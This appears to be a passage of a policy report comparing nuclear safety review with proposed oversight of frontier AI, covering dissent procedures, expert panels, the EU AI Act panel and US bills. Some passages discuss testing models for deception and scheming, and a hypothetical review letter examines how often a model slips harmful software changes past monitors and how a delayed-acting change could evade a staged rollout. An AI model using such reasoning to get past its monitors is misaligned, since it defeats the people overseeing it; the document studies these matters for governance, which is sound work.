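The hypothetical case would take 15 business days: two for the form and summary, seven for the panel, two for the decision and four for the appeal. The NRC now aims to decide a differing professional opinion (DPO) within 21 business days, not counting any appeal. Either schedule would take up a large part of a seven-week gap between releases, so a developer would have to decide what to do with the model while the case is pending.

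| Option | How it would work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short deadline | The company waits up to 15 business days | The panel can check calculations and repeat tests, but has little time for new research |
| Interim limits | The company releases the model to fewer users, or without the disputed feature | Customers get less, and the limits may rest on the evidence in dispute |
| Review after release | The panel works while customers use the model | If the reviewer is right, customers bear the harm until the company acts |
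| Hold for serious objections only | The panel's chair can delay the release if the possible harm is grave | Someone has to judge how serious the objection is before anyone has studied it |

A short deadline combined with interim limits looks best for a model that runs on the company's own computers. The panel would first decide whether the release could go ahead in some form, then take longer over the questions it could not settle. If the panel finds a problem, the company can tighten the limits within hours, so later review is much more useful than it is for a half-built reactor.

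A company cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, after publishing them, so any review has to come before publication. A company may also use a model widely among its own staff before selling it. Google DeepMind reviews high-risk internal uses as well as outside releases, and a dissent procedure should cover both.

### Where the procedure could fail

#### Too few independent experts

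Few people outside the companies can test a frontier model for deception. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR, a nonprofit that tests such models, had not evaluated GPT-5.5 directly, partly because METR lacked capacity. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all named Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, among their outside testers. A panel member from Apollo might therefore have to judge Apollo's own work. The NRC had the same difficulty with steam generator tubes.

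Developers could keep a list of experts who have already signed confidentiality agreements and passed security checks, and bar each expert from reviewing their own tests. Developers would have to pay the experts to be available, and the payments would make the experts less independent. Several developers could share the cost so that no single company is any expert's main client.

#### Trade secrets

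A panel needs to see confidential material to do its job, but it does not have to publish everything it sees. Outside testers already work under restrictions. OpenAI requires them to get approval before publishing results from pre-release testing, and it has the final say over which of their findings appear in its safety report. Google DeepMind writes its own summary of what its testers found.

A company could remove the detail in dispute, as the NRC did when it published Shanlai Lu's form without part of NuScale's assumption about mixing. OpenAI cites a METR report as an example of how to handle this risk. OpenAI reviewed and redacted the report, and METR told readers that it had not changed any conclusions as a result. A dissent panel could make a similar statement about its published summary, and the filer could add a sentence if they disagreed.

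#### Managers who want the release

At the NRC, the director whose office produced a position normally decides any DPO filed against it, which is already a weakness. Managers at an AI company may also have revenue, a launch date and their own shares at stake. The Future of Life Institute scored Google 8, Anthropic 5 and OpenAI 3 for having an impartial person to receive reports. A newsletter's analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the framework's governance section thin and criticised its reliance on internal judgement.

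Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a procedure for external review of the company's risk reports. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewers. This procedure could also serve as an appeal route for dissenting employees, but the trust decides when to use it. Employees would need the right to ask for a review and to get a written reply.

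A public body would not profit from a model's release. But if companies give it access to their models voluntarily, its managers may prefer a mild report because they worry about losing that access. These managers too should not be the only people who rule on an objection.

#### No settled pass mark

Peck could cite a specific requirement in Diablo Canyon's licence, but AI reviewers often have none to cite. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". It can also treat a model's misuse risk as more acceptable because rival models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

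Companies can also change the thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The outside reviewers for the institute's 2026 index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A reviewer cannot win a dispute over whether a model meets the standard if managers can change the standard before the dispute is settled, though there can be good reasons to revise a threshold that turns out to measure the wrong thing.

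The company should therefore write down the pass mark before testing starts, and the panel should apply the version in force on that date. Managers could still change it, but they would have to record the change and their reasons on the form. In the hypothetical case, the panel could establish that the tests did not rule out a deception rate of one in 600, but not whether that rate was acceptable, because nobody had set a limit.

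## A standing public review committee for frontier AI

A panel inside an AI company can estimate how often a model might deceive customers, but the company's managers decide what rate is acceptable. An outside committee could publish its own opinion on the acceptable rate, much as the reactor safeguards committee publishes its opinion on whether a reactor would be safe enough. Recent US proposals rely on other kinds of outside review.

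A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created a federal Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would instead have the government license private verifiers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, each of the largest developers would have to hire a verifier, which could examine the developer's unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The summary mentions neither a licence before release nor a standing committee of experts.

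Fathom, a group that supports the bill, argues that AI changes faster than any law, and that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods. But a verifier also has to keep its client, which may make it less independent. The bill's sponsors seem aware of this, since they would have Congress's audit agency report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government itself to examine each developer, with private verifiers as a possible addition.

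A standing committee could work with either system. Its members would read the verifier's or the government examiner's conclusions, as the nuclear committee reads those of the NRC staff, and publish their own view.

### Is nuclear regulation a useful model?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most are about weapons, arms races or international treaties. A smaller and newer group looks at domestic safety rules, including those of the NRC. Several works in this group recommend a single outside oversight body with a clear mandate and deep technical expertise. Some would let private auditors check a company's governance and security, but keep the most safety-critical model tests for a public body.

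Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024), in *When Code Isn't Law*, concede that regulators cannot directly analyse a deep learning system or audit it against a rule, because its behaviour emerges from training rather than design. They would still adapt the expert agencies used for aviation and nuclear power. It is also possible to support nuclear-style rules without believing that AI could wipe out humanity. Heidy Khlaaf argued for such rules in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, while calling the risk behind the extinction argument "hypothetical and unproven".

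In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear comparison for three reasons. AI has uses across the whole economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. Governments can restrict access to enriched uranium and plutonium, but AI has no equivalent ingredient, and some chips have gotten past even tight controls. Finally, a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

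The second and third reasons are good arguments against copying the treaties that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but they have little bearing on a review committee, which can judge whether a safety case is sound without controlling an ingredient. Horowitz and Kahn themselves suggest a better model in the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews drugs before companies can sell them. Their first reason is more of a problem. A reactor does one job at one site, but nobody could review every use of a general-purpose model, so a committee would have to limit each letter to a stated use.

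*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) questions the nuclear comparison on other grounds. Reactor accidents are usually more localised than a toxic chemical spreading through air and water, and AI may be closer to the chemical in how far and fast harm spreads and how hard it is to repair. If so, the case for reviewing AI before anyone uses it is stronger than the nuclear comparison suggests. The NRC already requires a permit before anyone builds even a test reactor.

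Hatz concludes that nuclear history can be useful even where nuclear technology and AI differ, because it includes failures to avoid. This modest claim fits the nuclear committee well.

### Which features the EU's panel already has

The closest existing body is the scientific panel created under the EU's AI Act. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the act's rules for general-purpose models. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* dates their appointment to 1 June 2026. They first met in person on 23 November (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). Most of the panel's working rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

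| Feature | Nuclear committee | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | Atomic Energy Act | AI Act, with most working rules in a separate regulation |
| Review before a decision | Compulsory for permits and licences to build and run power reactors | Not required before a model's release |
| Choice of topics | Needs the NRC commissioners' approval under the new rule | Members can start their own work |
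| Published opinions | Compulsory for reports on reactor applications | Compulsory, except for confidential matter |
| Members' dissents | Added comments, under the committee's bylaws | No provision in the regulation |
| Written reply | Usual practice, but rarely a legal duty | A decision within two weeks, with no duty to give reasons |

The EU's experts formally have more freedom to choose topics than the nuclear committee will have. They can decide at any time to prepare a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a model. But the regulation provides pay only for work the AI Office has requested, not for inquiries that members start themselves. An AI committee meant to find problems nobody has asked about would need its own budget.

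Voting thresholds also make it harder for a lone expert to act. If the member leading a task wants documents from a developer, a third of the panel, or 20 of the 60 members, must first authorise the request. That member must then show that the task is impossible without the documents, and the AI Office decides whether to ask for them. An alert needs a majority of all members, which is 31. If one failed with 30 votes in favour, the regulation would not require anyone to tell the public about the vote.

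Signed dissents would help with this, and they are the easiest feature to copy because they require almost no resources and do not depend on a licensing system. The EU panel could probably add them to its rules of procedure with its secretariat's agreement.

Replies need a firmer rule. When the AI Office refuses a request for documents, it must give the panel its reasons, but when it decides not to act on an alert, the regulation requires it only to close the alert. The Office could therefore meet its two-week deadline without answering the experts' technical argument, and leave the alert unresolved. A law could require a reasoned answer to every recommendation, and to any dissent that raises a separate technical point.

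Developers' own oversight bodies have fewer of these features. Under Anthropic's policy as it stood in late 2025, before releasing a model, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a much weaker duty than waiting for a published opinion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) noted that the board had no designated risk committee. The company also promised an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers would check whether it had followed its procedures, not whether a model was safe. The board could change all of this by approving a new policy, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

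The EU's code of practice for these developers goes a little further. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies following the code must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning and monitoring risk, and for providing assurance about it. They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. These duties could improve a company's internal review, but they do not create a public one.

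### What a letter might contain

Barrett and colleagues (2026) have already tried something like a committee review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* examines the published safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model, or which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees the phrase "internal deployment" covered.

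Google DeepMind had argued that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to do severe harm. In reply, the reviewers cited the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. That harm required no stealth, because the update went through a trusted route and ordinary checks failed. Their other main example, the trading firm Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million through a software error in 2012, is weaker because it falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

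The following letter is hypothetical. A company wants its model to approve changes to the software behind its cloud services. In its safety case, the company claims that the model cannot cause a severe outage because the model is not stealthy enough to get a harmful change past the company's monitors. A committee of nine has reviewed the evidence, and a government agency must answer the committee's letter before the company can go ahead.

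> This letter covers one version of the model, used only to approve software changes, and expires after six months, or earlier if the company gives the model new tools. The committee concludes that the model is unlikely to get a deliberately harmful change past the monitors. Testers told it to try 400 times, and the monitors caught 396 of the attempts. The committee also concludes that the company has not ruled out the model causing a severe outage by mistake. In a trial, 3 of the 20,000 changes it approved would have caused one if an engineer had not stepped in. At the planned 2,000 changes a day, that is about one every three days. The committee recommends that the company send each change to 1 percent of customers first and wait an hour before sending it to the rest. One member disagrees with the first conclusion, because the monitors missed one attempt in 100 and one harmful change could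 be enough to cut off a hospital. This member believes the company should not use the model for this work until it has shown that the monitors miss fewer than one in 1,000.

The agency must reply in writing within ten business days. It accepts the recommendation and answers the dissent by saying that the company will switch the model off the first time the monitors catch it attempting a harmful change. If they catch 99 attempts in 100, the chance that one gets through before the model is switched off is about 1 percent, however many times it tries. The agency allows the use for six months but orders 3,000 more tests, because 3,000 attempts without a miss would meet the member's standard at the usual confidence level. It adds that the one-hour wait would limit any damage to 1 percent of customers.

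This reply deals with the member's calculation, but its last point is wrong because a deliberately harmful change could be written to do nothing for a day. The wait therefore protects mainly against mistakes. The 1 percent figure also holds only if a model acting on its own would be no better at hiding than one following a tester's instructions. Outside experts could point out both problems because the letter and the reply are public.

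### Obstacles

The nuclear committee's letters are influential partly because companies need a licence, but US AI developers do not need one to release a model. President Trump's AI order of 2 June 2026 states that it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created a licensing regime anyway, through steps such as the export controls it applied to Anthropic's Mythos model ten days later. Government testers also examine models before release under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the CHRO Association's *Trump administration reverses course increasing oversight of AI*. But these separate interventions and agreements do not provide regular applications for a committee to review.

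Congress could require a committee letter for something other than a licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities and risks by the day they deploy it. A law could require them to submit the report some weeks earlier, so that the committee could publish its letter first. The committee could also advise on the act's emergency orders, because a provisional order suspending a model would expire after 45 days, leaving time for advice on whether to issue a final one. Since 2 August, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. At the current pace of releases, a committee could not write about every one, so its members would need to choose the uses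 with the most at stake.

Much of the evidence would be confidential. The AI Office can demand it, and sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But if the scientific panel asks for documents, only the member leading the task and the two colleagues assigned to it can read them. The other 57 would have to rely largely on those three when voting on an alert. A committee of about ten could instead give every member access, discuss trade secrets in closed sessions as the nuclear committee does, and publish a letter that includes its conclusions but omits the sensitive details.

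Many of the best-qualified candidates work for developers, used to work for them or hope to. The EU bars panel members from working for a developer during their two-year term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, and requires them to publish their interests. Members can still take a job with a developer as soon as they leave. The European Commission found 60 people willing to serve under these rules, so a smaller committee should be possible. It would need to pay enough to compete with consulting work, and to bar members from reviewing anything they had helped to build.

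A reactor design changes slowly, while a developer can update a model every few weeks. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, similarly argues that the Food and Drug Administration's approval process was designed for static physical devices. Barrett and colleagues point out that a safety case may depend on the claim that a model lacks an ability that the company is trying to improve. They want each case to state how long it is valid and what behaviour would invalidate it. An expiry date on the committee's letter would serve the same purpose. The committee would also need a rule for when an update is large enough to require a new review, or companies could avoid review by making many small changes.

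The lack of experience is harder to fix. The nuclear committee can compare a new water-cooled reactor with decades of records from similar plants, but AI reviewers have few established methods. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation depends on severe-risk evaluations and outside audits whose methods do not yet exist. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that none of the research it lists on safety cases for AI alignment had gone through formal peer review. A committee's approval could therefore give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies.

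An AI committee could write that it has too little information and list the experiments that would help, as the nuclear committee did over Fermi 1. It should also be able to publish a letter that neither supports nor opposes a release, so members do not feel pushed into a verdict they cannot defend.

### What belongs in the law

When the NRC narrowed the nuclear committee's work under Executive Order 14300, the committee kept two of its strongest features, compulsory review of power reactor applications and publication of its reports, because Congress had written them into the Atomic Energy Act. Automatic review of licence renewals and the freedom to take up general safety questions were based on NRC rules or custom, so the agency could remove them without asking Congress.

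The same weakness exists in Europe. The AI Act gives the panel the power to issue alerts. But the members' right to start other work, the duty to publish their opinions and the two-week deadline are in the implementing regulation, which the European Commission could amend without a vote in the European Parliament.

Anyone drafting a law for an AI committee should therefore assume that a later government may keep only what the text requires. The law should specify when a review is compulsory, what evidence members can see, and the deadline for a reasoned reply. It should give members the right to choose other topics and require publication of their letters and dissents. It should also fix a budget and a minimum number of members. The Atomic Energy Act sets only a maximum number of members, so a government that disliked the reactor safeguards committee could leave seats empty.

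Even a detailed law would not protect the agency that receives the letters. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* calls on federal policymakers to restore the NRC's independence from the White House. A committee can keep all its legal powers and still be advising officials who fear being fired if they take its advice. Publishing the letters matters most then, because Congress, the courts and the press can read them too.

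A long list of compulsory duties also has a drawback, as the nuclear committee's routine reviews of licence renewals showed. An AI law could avoid this by letting the members vote to skip a review, as long as they publish their reasons and neither the agency nor the developer can decide for them.
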